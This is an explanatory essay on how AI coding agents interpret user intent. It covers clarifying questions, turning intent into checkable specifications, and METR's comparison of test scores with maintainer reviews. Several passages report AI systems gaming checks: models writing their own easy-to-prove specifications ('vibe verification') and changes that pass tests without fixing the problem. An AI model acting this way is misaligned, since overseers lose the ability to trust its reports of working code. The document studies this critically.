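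OpenAI and Anthropic both rank the sources of instructions. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within those applications. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model should follow "the letter and spirit of higher-authority instructions" when instructions conflict. Anthropic likewise distinguishes between itself, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Askell and Carlsmith call these parties "principals", meaning people whose instructions a model should give weight to, and distinguish them from people whose *interests* a model should consider, such as third parties.

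That distinction helps clarify how the agent should treat the account holders. They cannot instruct the agent, and they may disagree with each other, but a break-in would harm them. Their interests should limit what the agent does without giving them control over the design. The clinic's patients were in a similar position.

The rankings are less useful for a disagreement inside one organisation. The programmer knows why the change would help and has the right to make many decisions without explaining them. But the people responsible for the whole project set the policy, and they may not have given the programmer authority to overrule it. Askell and Carlsmith's principle of autonomy covers decisions within the user's "own life and purview", and a company's security policy is probably outside a programmer's. However, project documents go out of date, and the programmer may know that the company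 dropped this policy last month.

The agent therefore shouldn't choose silently between the request and the policy. It could make the links reusable only on the test system, where no real accounts are at risk, and tell the programmer why. If the programmer wants the change for real customers, someone with authority over the policy should approve it.

### Should users be held to their words?

There is a good case for doing exactly what users ask. Their words are the only part of their intent that everyone can read. A second person can compare the work with the request, and if the work is wrong, the user can see what to change in the next request. An agent that keeps acting on its own theory of the user's goals is harder to predict, and it may make changes nobody asked for, which someone then has to review. For businesses, a contract or budget may also depend on the exact scope of the work.

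But literal obedience requires the user to foresee every problem, and the user is often the person least able to do that. The shop owner asked for help because they couldn't build a password reset themselves. Even clear words can mislead. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) imagined a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

A reasonable compromise is to hold users to the choices they make, not to what they leave out. If a user says "Make the links reusable," the agent can warn against it but should then do it if the user has the authority. If the request doesn't mention reuse, the user hasn't made a choice about it, so they aren't changing their mind when they complain that the links are reusable.

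Once users have seen a result, they can easily think they always wanted something else. It is therefore fairer to judge the agent on what it could have learned at the time from the request, the files and the conversation, or by asking the user if they were available. A preference the agent could not have learned in these ways is still a reason to change the work, and the work may still fail validation, but the agent did not misread the request.

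### The cost of a question

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first draft of the Spec, lists asking clarifying questions when necessary as a default behaviour. The difficulty is judging when a question is necessary. Every question interrupts someone, and Askell and Carlsmith count asking more questions than a simple task needs as a fault.

The trade-off can be put as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the extra cost of a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of asking. If the user's answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

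*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose each question takes the user three minutes, including the time to return to what they were doing. The other figures here are also invented.

| Decision | Chance the guess is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost of guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the "reset" button | 30% | 5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | Guess |
| Whether a link works only once | 1% | 60 minutes | 0.6 minutes | Guess that it does |
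| How long a link lasts | 10% | 60 minutes | 6 minutes | Ask |
| Whether to delete accounts with no confirmed email address | 2% | 1,500 minutes | 30 minutes | Ask |

The agent is much less sure about the button than about the accounts, but it should ask about the accounts, because deleting the wrong ones would take days to repair. If a mistake would waste 60 minutes, asking saves time on average when the chance of being wrong is above 5%.

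Asking doesn't always settle the matter, because the user may misunderstand the question or not know the answer. If asking how long a link should last would prevent only half of the wrong guesses, it would save three minutes on average, exactly as much time as asking takes.

The agent can also make a wrong guess easier to correct. It could put the link's expiry time in a setting that takes five minutes to change, choose one hour, and mention this in its summary. A 10% chance of losing five minutes averages half a minute. If reading the note takes another fifteen seconds, the user spends 45 seconds on average, compared with three minutes for a question. This works only if the user reads the summary, and it would not work for deleted accounts. An agent can also save time by asking its questions together. If two of the three minutes go to the interruption, five separate questions take fifteen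 minutes and a list of five takes seven.

If an agent working alone overnight stops at midnight to ask a question, the user may lose the whole night's work. It would be better for the agent to look for gaps in the instructions before the user leaves, or to continue with any parts of the task that do not depend on the answer.

A more serious limitation is that the formula applies only to doubts the agent has identified. An agent that never considers whether somebody could use a link twice has no probability to put into the formula and no question to ask.

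### How often models ask, and how much it helps

To study whether AI systems ask when they should, researchers have removed information from complete tasks. For *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard (2025) rewrote short programming problems by hand to make them ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. A good programmer would have asked about the missing or conflicting details, but the models wrote code instead in more than 60% of their responses.

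*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) tested agents on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A language model shortened the task descriptions so that details went missing. Some agents received the full description and some only the short one. Others received the short one but could question a simulated user, a second model with access to the full text. Being able to question the user improved the agents' success by up to 74% over working from the short description alone. But the models had trouble distinguishing complete requests from incomplete ones, and tended not to ask questions unless their instructions encouraged it.

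Having one agent look for missing information and another write the code seems to help. Edwards and Schuster (2026) built and tested such a system in *Ask or Assume?*, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a shortened version of the same 500 tasks. It solved 69.4%, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The gain of 41 tasks brought the results close to those of agents with full descriptions. The system also saved its questions for the harder tasks.

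These results probably overstate how much asking would help in an office. A simulated user with the full description knows every answer, replies at once and never gets annoyed, so the experiments measure the benefits of asking but few of its drawbacks. They also count a task as solved when the code passes the project's tests, even if it doesn't meet the users' needs.

AI systems often guess unstated requirements correctly, which makes it harder to decide when they should ask. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang et al., 2025) found that models met requirements missing from their prompts 41.1% of the time. But prompts with missing requirements were also twice as likely to give worse results after a change to the model or the prompt. If an agent makes password reset links single-use without being told to, the developer can't count on the next version to do the same.

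*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh et al., 2025) examined records of ordinary conversations and found that AI assistants were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification.

Training models to ask more questions would not necessarily help, because poor questions do harm. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou and colleagues, 2023) reports a large study of people using a search system that asked about their queries. Good questions improved people's performance and satisfaction, but questions of low or middling quality were harmful, and Zou and colleagues concluded that in such cases it may be better to ask none. A wrong guess can have far worse consequences when someone is commissioning software than when they are searching the web, but a bad question wastes the user's time in both.

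A user's answer to a clarifying question can come too late to help much if the AI system has already started work. Laban and colleagues (2025) gave models the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several messages in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models often made early assumptions, attempted a full solution too soon and then relied on it too heavily. A user who answers a question halfway through a job may therefore do better to start a new conversation with a request that includes the answer.

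## How can intent be turned into checks, and who checks the checks?

A user's answer to a clarifying question is also in ordinary language, so an AI system can misread it just as it can misread the request. The developer with the faulty password reset did better by writing down that a link must not work a second time, because a tool could run that as a test. In *Intent Formalization*, Microsoft researcher Lahiri (2026) calls this kind of translation *intent formalisation* and defines it as automatically turning what a user informally wants into specifications that a computer can check.

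Lahiri's main example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, so [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which leaves [1, 3, 4]. Someone tidying a mailing list wants the first, while someone running a competition won by the lowest unique bid needs the second. A language model will typically write the first program, which runs without errors and looks right to anyone who isn't thinking about the second meaning.

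The example comes from HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems, and its programmer wanted the second reading. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, gave such descriptions to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and asked it for *postconditions*, which are statements that must be true whenever a function finishes. Here GPT-4 produced one for each reading. The one that matches the programmer's intent is

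`all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in return_list)`

In words, every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list. [1, 3, 4] satisfies this, but [1, 2, 3, 4] doesn't, because the original has two 2s. A programmer can choose between the two postconditions before seeing any code.

### From examples to proofs

Lahiri places checkable specifications on a spectrum from partial to complete.

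| Form of check | For "remove duplicates" | What it rules out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] must give [1, 3, 4] | Programs that get this list wrong | Very little, but somebody has to pick revealing examples |
| Runtime contract | After each run, the program checks the postcondition | Any result that breaks the rule, on whatever lists users supply | Running time, and the fault comes to light only when it happens |
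| Logical contract | A tool proves the postcondition for every possible list | Programs that could ever break the rule | A more exacting specification, a proof and a suitable programming language |
| Domain-specific language | A tool generates the program from a complete description | Any mismatch between description and program | A special language and generator for each type of task |

Tests and runtime contracts work in any common programming language, but they can be slow to run. To check the postcondition above, the computer searches the whole original list once for each number in the result, so a list of 100,000 different numbers takes about ten billion comparisons.

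Runtime contracts can check facts about the world that proofs have to assume. The clinic's reminder tool could have checked that each number was a mobile before texting it, which would have raised an alarm about the landlines on the first morning.

Logical contracts need a language such as Dafny or Verus, in which programmers write conditions alongside the code and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the code always meets them. 3DGen, a system Lahiri describes, is at the far end of the spectrum. It uses AI agents to translate the prose of internet standards into a language for describing data formats. A compiler then turns each description into a parser, a program that reads data in that format. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 network formats. The compiler guarantees that each parser matches its description, so nobody has to verify that, but a mistake in the description carries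 over into the parser.

Teams can combine these forms, for example by testing a postcondition before trying to prove it. Lahiri suggests starting with a few lightweight checks at the points where different AI systems would write different programs from the same request.

### Measuring a specification

A specification can reject correct work or accept incorrect work. Lahiri calls a specification *sound* if it does not reject correct behaviour and *complete* if it rejects incorrect behaviour. An unsound specification therefore causes false rejections and an incomplete one causes false acceptances. (Researchers who build verifiers often use "sound" for a tool that never passes a faulty program, which is close to the opposite.)

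Both properties can be estimated from a set *T* of example inputs and outputs, even before anyone has written the program. A specification *S* is sound for *T* if it accepts every pair (*i*, *o*) in *T*. To estimate completeness, one replaces each correct output *o* with altered outputs *o*′ and works out

completeness = altered outputs that *S* rejects ÷ all altered outputs

Lahiri uses a fraction because some inputs have several acceptable outputs, so a good specification may be right to accept an altered one.

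GPT-4's postcondition for "remove duplicates" does badly on this measure. Lahiri's version also requires every number that occurs exactly once in the original to appear in the result. Here are the results of applying both postconditions to the correct output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] and to four altered outputs chosen for illustration.

| Result | GPT-4's postcondition | Lahiri's two rules |
|---|---|---|
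| [1, 3, 4] (correct) | Accept | Accept |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | Reject | Reject |
| [ ] (empty) | Accept | Reject |
| [1, 1, 3, 4] | Accept | Accept |
| [4, 3, 1] | Accept | Accept |

Both specifications are sound for this example, but GPT-4's postcondition scores 25% for completeness and Lahiri's pair of rules scores 50%. The pair still accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate. A third rule against duplicates in the result would reject that list and raise the score to 75%. [4, 3, 1] is a mistake only if the user cares about order, which the request doesn't specify.

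The score also depends on which alterations are used. Almost any specification will reject random nonsense, so Lahiri wants alterations that resemble the mistakes people and AI systems make. Endres and colleagues got theirs by having language models write many programs from the same description, then keeping the ones that gave wrong answers. They also point out that soundness isn't enough on its own, because the postcondition "true" never rejects a correct program but never rejects an incorrect one either.

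People can miss an incomplete specification even when they are looking for one. Lahiri discusses a Dafny contract, written by GPT-4, for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. It had two conditions:

- If a value is in the result, it is in both lists.
- The result contains no repeats.

Expert reviewers had rated this contract "strong", but an empty list satisfies both conditions for any inputs, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass. For the inputs [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the contract correctly rejects [2, 3, 5] and [2, 2, 3], but it accepts [2] and the empty list as well as the correct [2, 3]. Changing "if" to "if and only if" in the first condition fixes this by requiring every common value to appear. The experts probably knew what the function was for and assumed that the contract included this requirement. Automated checks of the same collection found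 three specifications that the experts had mislabelled and two with inconsistencies from copying and pasting.

### Why the user has the final say

Good scores don't show that a specification is right. Suppose an AI system misunderstands "remove duplicates" and writes both the specification and the examples. Its example will pair [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] with [1, 2, 3, 4], and a specification based on the same misunderstanding can score 100% on both measures. The scores are a form of verification because they compare one description with another.

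The second condition in the common-elements contract has the same difficulty. If one list is [1, 2, 2] and the other is [2, 2, 3], should the result contain one 2 or two? Someone comparing topics in two courses wants one, while someone matching the boxes in a delivery to an order wants two. Analyzing the contract further can't settle which is correct, and Lahiri concludes that the user is the only "oracle for specification correctness".

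Someone has to present the choices to users and any other stakeholders in a form they can judge. Most people can't read Dafny, but they can say whether [2, 2] is the answer they wanted.

### Asking about examples

TiCoder, a system by Lahiri and other researchers, is built on that idea. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe the procedure:

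1. A language model writes many candidate programs and many candidate tests from the user's request.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It chooses the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the test is right.
4. The user answers yes, no or "undefined", which means that the function isn't meant to handle that input.
5. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with a yes or no, then asks about another test if necessary.
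6. The user gets the remaining programs in ranked order, along with the approved tests.

TiCoder scores a test by counting the programs that pass and the programs that fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. For example, of ten candidate programs for "remove duplicates", six might keep one copy of each repeated number and four might drop repeated numbers altogether. A test that expects [1, 3, 4] from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] scores 4/6, or about 0.67, and either answer from the user eliminates at least four programs. A test that expects [1, 2, 3] from [1, 2, 3] scores 0 because all ten programs pass, so the user's answer would not help TiCoder choose between them.

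The method sometimes wastes a question. For one function, the test TiCoder ranked highest used an empty list. Of the programs, 8 returned the output specified in the test, 11 returned something else, and 61 crashed. The function wasn't meant to handle empty lists, so the right answer was "undefined" and TiCoder could not discard any programs.

A more serious weakness is that TiCoder ranks tests by how much the candidate programs disagree on them. If every candidate for a password reset lets people use a link twice, they all fail a test that forbids reuse. That test scores 0 and goes to the bottom of the list, although the developer most needed to see it.

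On short problems, users would need to answer few questions. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier paper on TiCoder, reports an average of 1.7 questions on one collection of problems and 1.5 on another to reach a test that matched the intent. In the later paper's experiments, a version of GPT-4 got 67% of the first collection right without TiCoder, 82% after one yes-or-no question and 84% after five. A correct program, rather than people, answered the questions in these experiments, and Fakhoury and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what real users could achieve.

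They also ran a study in which 15 people each did three tasks. In each task, participants had to find the correct program among five suggestions or decide that none was correct. For one task, they saw all five programs. For another, they first judged whether two tests were right, and the system removed the programs that conflicted with their answers. For the third, they had to supply the expected outputs themselves.

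| | No tests | Judge two tests | Supply two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not. Both ways of using tests significantly reduced mental load.

One task shows why supplying outputs was harder. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw a test expecting 0 for [1, 2, 4, 6] correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves put 3. A mistake like this makes the system throw out every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a test that wrongly proposed 3.

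The jump to 84% is encouraging, but the conditions suited TiCoder. The researchers used three short functions and picked tests they knew would eliminate one or two of the suggestions. Participants could not edit the code, and the intent they were checking came from the researchers, who explained it when asked. Most participants were PhD students, although Lahiri calls them professional developers. The study shows that examples help people recognise a program that matches a short description, but it didn't test whether examples help someone discover what they want from a whole application.

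### Postconditions for existing code

Programmers already record a lot of intent in the comments that explain their functions. Endres and colleagues tested whether language models could turn these comments into useful postconditions, using Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. The postconditions caught 64 bugs, or one in eight according to Lahiri. Some were bugs that Daikon, an older tool, had missed. Daikon infers rules from a program's observed behaviour, so it cannot distinguish intended behaviour from a consistent mistake.

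One of the 64 bugs was in a mathematics library function that, according to its comment, returned a line with its direction reversed. The function kept only about ten digits of the direction, which caused errors far from the origin. Using the comment and code but not the bug report, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition requiring the new direction to be the exact opposite of the old one, and the faulty function failed it.

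The researchers counted a bug as caught when a postcondition distinguished the faulty version from the repaired one. A developer at work has no repaired version, so when a check fails, they have to find out whether the code or the postcondition is wrong. More complete postconditions are also easier to get wrong. For a function that replaces spaces in a text with other characters, GPT-4 wrote a single postcondition meant to cover the full behaviour, but it contained a mistake. When the researchers asked for a simpler one, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition requiring only that no spaces remain, which was correct but would miss many bugs.

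Anthropic has similarly used an agent that infers general properties of code and then looks for inputs that break them. It found bugs in the widely used Python packages NumPy, SciPy and Pandas. The team extensively validated the bugs by hand before reporting them to the developers.

### Plans, proofs and "vibe verification"

Many programmers who use coding agents first write a specification in ordinary language. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* presents Spec Kit, a set of tools in which this specification guides the agent's plan, task list and code. The work has four phases, and the programmer checks the result of each before starting the next. Microsoft (2025) argues that a team should discuss the requirements before it has working code, because afterward they are hard to separate from the decisions already built into the code.

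A written plan gives stakeholders something to read and correct, much as the concept of operations does at NASA. Lahiri objects that a computer can't check the code against such a plan. If an agent ignores a sentence in it, a person has to notice.

*PDD Kit* (2026) is an attempt to close that gap. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, published this prototype for "proof-driven development" (PDD) with Microsoft Research in November 2026. An AI system reads the project's code, asks the team questions and records their decisions in an *intent artifact*, a plain-language document that two reviewers must approve. Where possible, PDD Kit turns the decisions into conditions in Verus and proves that the agent's code meets them. It uses tests for the parts that a proof can't cover, such as user interfaces and other companies' cryptography software, and labels each result as proved or tested. If the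 conditions contradict each other, the team has to make another decision.

GitHub Next does not recommend simply asking a model to prove its own code correct, because a model that writes its own specification tends to choose statements that are easy to prove and "rule out almost nothing". It calls this "vibe verification" and considers a tick next to the wrong specification worse than no tick, because it looks like assurance. One of its example requirements is that only administrators' accounts get administrator tokens, the digital passes that give access to a system's controls. A weak version might require only that no token is blank, and the proof would then succeed even if the program gave an administrator token to every visitor.

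*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) lists other ways a true theorem can be useless. It may apply only under conditions that can never occur, which also happens when AI systems misformalise mathematics. Or it may hold only because the model of the program never reaches the situation that matters. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in persuading people that experts are still necessary, but anyone can check their examples.

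Human approval makes vibe verification less likely in PDD Kit. But GitHub Next wants teams without training in formal methods to use it, so many reviewers will judge the plain-language document and not the Verus conditions. They could miss a mistake in the translation between the two, and whether AI systems can catch such mistakes is a separate question.

### What 123 verified libraries leave open

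The largest recent demonstration of AI-written proofs avoided most of these difficulties by choosing a property that hardly anyone would dispute. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines.

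The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. The project turned the expected result of these tests into a statement about every input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover 239 test programs on a model of one type of processor running Linux, with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. Rocq, a proof checker, confirmed the proofs.

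That is valuable because attackers use memory errors to take over computers. While writing the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

But not crashing has very little to do with what each library is for. For example, libexpat reads XML files, and a version that ignored every file and reported an empty document could also exit normally every time. In Lahiri's terms, "does not crash" is a sound but very incomplete specification for almost any library. This is also why the project could cover 123 libraries without asking each one's users what they wanted.

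Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a *logic bug* as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a program can let someone use a password reset link twice without crashing or misusing memory.

Proofs can cover more when people have already agreed in writing on what a program should do. OpenNET reports that the same project also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, conforms to the public standard RFC 1950. That proof covers the software's output as well as whether it crashes.

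In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties proved and list what the proof assumes. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes describes finding a memory error while testing another verified version of zlib, written in Lean. The error was in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs need in order to run.

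### Is a full specification as hard to write as the program?

Critics of formal methods have long objected that complete specifications are hard to write, and AI has only made the proofs easier. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models suit proof writing because a proof checker rejects their mistakes, so they can try again. The checker can't catch mistakes in the specification, because it has nothing to compare the specification with. Tolmach and Klaus welcome easier proofs but think that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. Their example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines that took experts years to specify.

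The objection is stronger for some kinds of software than for others. A sorting program can be long and intricate, but its specification only requires the result to be in order and contain the same items as the input. Payroll software consists mostly of rules about tax, overtime and leave, which a full specification would have to repeat. Repeating them can still expose mistakes if a second person works from the original rules, but that person's time is expensive.

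A specification can be useful without being complete, like the developer's one sentence about the reset link. Lahiri also points out that one rule about a whole module can replace hundreds of rules about single functions. He lists knowing which sentences to write as an unsolved problem, because comparing many candidate programs, as TiCoder does, takes a lot of computation for large programs.

Most requests are also for changes to an existing program. Someone who asks an agent to "add caching" (storing results for reuse) wants the program to run faster but otherwise behave as before. The existing code and tests describe much of the behaviour to preserve, but they may also describe behaviour that nobody wanted. Researchers have mostly studied small, self-contained functions, and Lahiri says it isn't clear what a postcondition would mean for some parts of real systems, such as code that responds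 to events.

Keles expects specifications to get harder to write as software gets closer to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state some requirements for a seat, such as its width and the load it must bear, but they need people to sit in it to find out whether it is comfortable.

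## How often does AI-written code pass its tests and fail its reviewers?

In open-source software projects, a contributor proposes a change in a *pull request*, and a *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the project's code, reviews it. Maintainers consider more than whether the code passes its tests. They can *merge* the change (make it part of the project), ask for corrections or turn it down. The same code is also tested, so researchers can count how often the maintainer's decision differs from the test results.

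### How SWE-bench grades a change

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark for coding agents, built from the history of 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each problem starts with an *issue*, such as a bug report or a request for a feature, that a human programmer has already resolved. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the human fix. Once the agent has changed the code, the grader runs two sets of tests:

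- tests that fail on the old code and pass if the issue is fixed
- regression tests, which pass both before and after the human fix.

The agent solves the problem only if its code passes every test. The agent can't read these *hidden tests*, so it can't tailor its code to them. The human fix serves as the *reference solution*. The first set of tests comes from the same pull request as that fix, so it checks what one programmer thought worth checking about one solution.

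SWE-bench Verified, the 500-problem set used in the experiments on clarifying questions, is a version of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three people on each, to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

### What maintainers thought of the same code

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared SWE-bench Verified's grades with the decisions of four active maintainers. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The changes came from Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

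The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, without being told whether a person or an AI system had written each one. They accepted each change or asked for corrections, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the change was to something they would merge. Their decisions were hypothetical, because the projects had resolved the underlying issues long before.

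Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only about 68% of these. METR used that figure as the baseline, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the average agent passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, while maintainers accepted its work on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

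The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the differences may reflect individual maintainers as much as the projects.

METR also estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The exact lengths are uncertain because SWE-bench has few long tasks, but METR considers it well established that the tests give a much higher figure.

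### Bad style, or a bug that is still there?

Some rejected changes did not fix the problem or had bugs of their own. Others fixed it but broke something elsewhere in the project. The tests were supposed to catch both kinds of fault, so these are false acceptances by almost any standard. Maintainers also rejected working changes for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions.

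*Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, The Decoder's article on the study, reports that many rejections were for basic functional errors, not just style. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than 3.5, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without solving the problem. Acceptance barely rose with Claude Opus 4, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

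Maintainers rejecting nearly finished work over small details can't explain most of the gap between the agents' test scores and their review scores. METR checked this by counting a change as successful if a maintainer judged it to be more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores.

### How far the result can be trusted

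The agents had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not have produced mergeable code, and it expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems.

The study favoured the agents in other ways. Maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask a contributor to add, and the researchers removed stray debugging files before the review. The maintainers also reviewed the changes without the automated checks that usually run on a pull request. But some maintainers may have recognised the human changes from the project's history and accepted them for that reason. If so, the true baseline is below 68% and the adjusted gap is smaller than 24 points.

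METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. It had maintainers review 31 such changes, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid change had failed the tests. Correcting for this made little difference to the results, but METR had not picked those changes at random.

### How much repair does a passing change need?

A rejected change may still be useful if someone can fix it quickly. METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, estimated repair times. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. It passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's researchers examined 15 of its changes, including four that had passed all the tests, and found that none could be merged without further work.

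They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a change mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The original programmers had averaged 1.3 hours per task from scratch, so even a passing change left about a third of the work. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not implement the main function correctly.

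These repair times are rough guesses by people who did not maintain the projects. The tasks were also much larger than those in the 2026 study, with human solutions that changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17. But the times show why a working program can still create a lot of work for the person who asked for it. METR started the study partly to understand an earlier experiment in which AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down.

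### Has the gap narrowed?

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's comparison with models released in 2026, so we don't know whether the gap has narrowed. The newest model in that study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. Much stronger models have replaced it, and we can't assume the 24-point figure applies to them.

The study's trend estimates are too uncertain to establish how the gap between maintainer acceptance and automated scores is changing. Acceptance seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could have been growing, shrinking or staying the same.

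*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further, concluding from the same merge rates that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Its author repeatedly left out one model and predicted its result from the others, and a flat line predicted the missing results slightly better than a rising one. But with only five models, the test could easily miss a real improvement. Commenters also objected that the study mixed flagship models with smaller ones and ended before Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers considered a clear advance.

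Newer benchmarks show how well recent models meet standards beyond passing tests, although they don't measure the same gap. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks created with maintainers of 36 open-source projects. The maintainers decided which faults would stop them from merging a change, and a change with any of these faults scores zero. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

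Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that by October, the best score on a harder version of the benchmark was 45.5%, from Claude Opus 5.5. The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, fell much further, from 44.2% to 17.7%. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents. The benchmark's scores also combine functional tests with judgements of quality, so they don't show how many changes passed the tests but failed on quality.

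*sudo L7* (2026) tested whether agents could exercise the judgement of a senior engineer. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of its attempts, 20 percentage points more than Fable 5.1. In one failed attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 built a system for splitting donations, with 267 passing tests, although the software already had that feature. The agent should have pointed this out and asked what the user needed.

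In *SecProbe* (2026), a security expert judged eight of 100 security fixes incomplete, although all 100 had passed their tests. The expert reviewed only the fixes on which two AI judgements differed widely, so there may have been other incomplete ones.

Some maintainers have noticed a large improvement. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. He recalls that AI fixes used to be wrong or superficial, but that over the past year most have started to land "in the right ballpark". This is one experienced maintainer's impression of one project. Together with the benchmark scores, it suggests that models are producing more acceptable code, but test scores have risen too, so the gap between passing tests and passing review may not have narrowed.

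### What happens on GitHub

GitHub records whether a project merged each pull request, so merge rates on real projects might seem to offer a simpler answer. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates a merge probability of 84.3% for Claude's pull requests and 73.5% for OpenAI Codex's.

But merge rates depend heavily on which projects receive the pull requests. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines files that programmers use to set up servers and networks. Projects merged 78.9% of human pull requests and 87.4% of those that agents had written without disclosing it. But within the same project, the undisclosed agents' requests were about 4 percentage points less likely to be merged. The agents' overall merge rate was higher because more of their requests went to projects that merge most of what they receive.

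Comparisons within projects are therefore more informative. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than human ones from the same authors. This is consistent with METR's result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reviewers' standards, because some pull requests fail when they duplicate other work or nobody follows them up. People can also discard an agent's worst work before a maintainer sees it, which would raise the merge rate. METR's design did not allow this.

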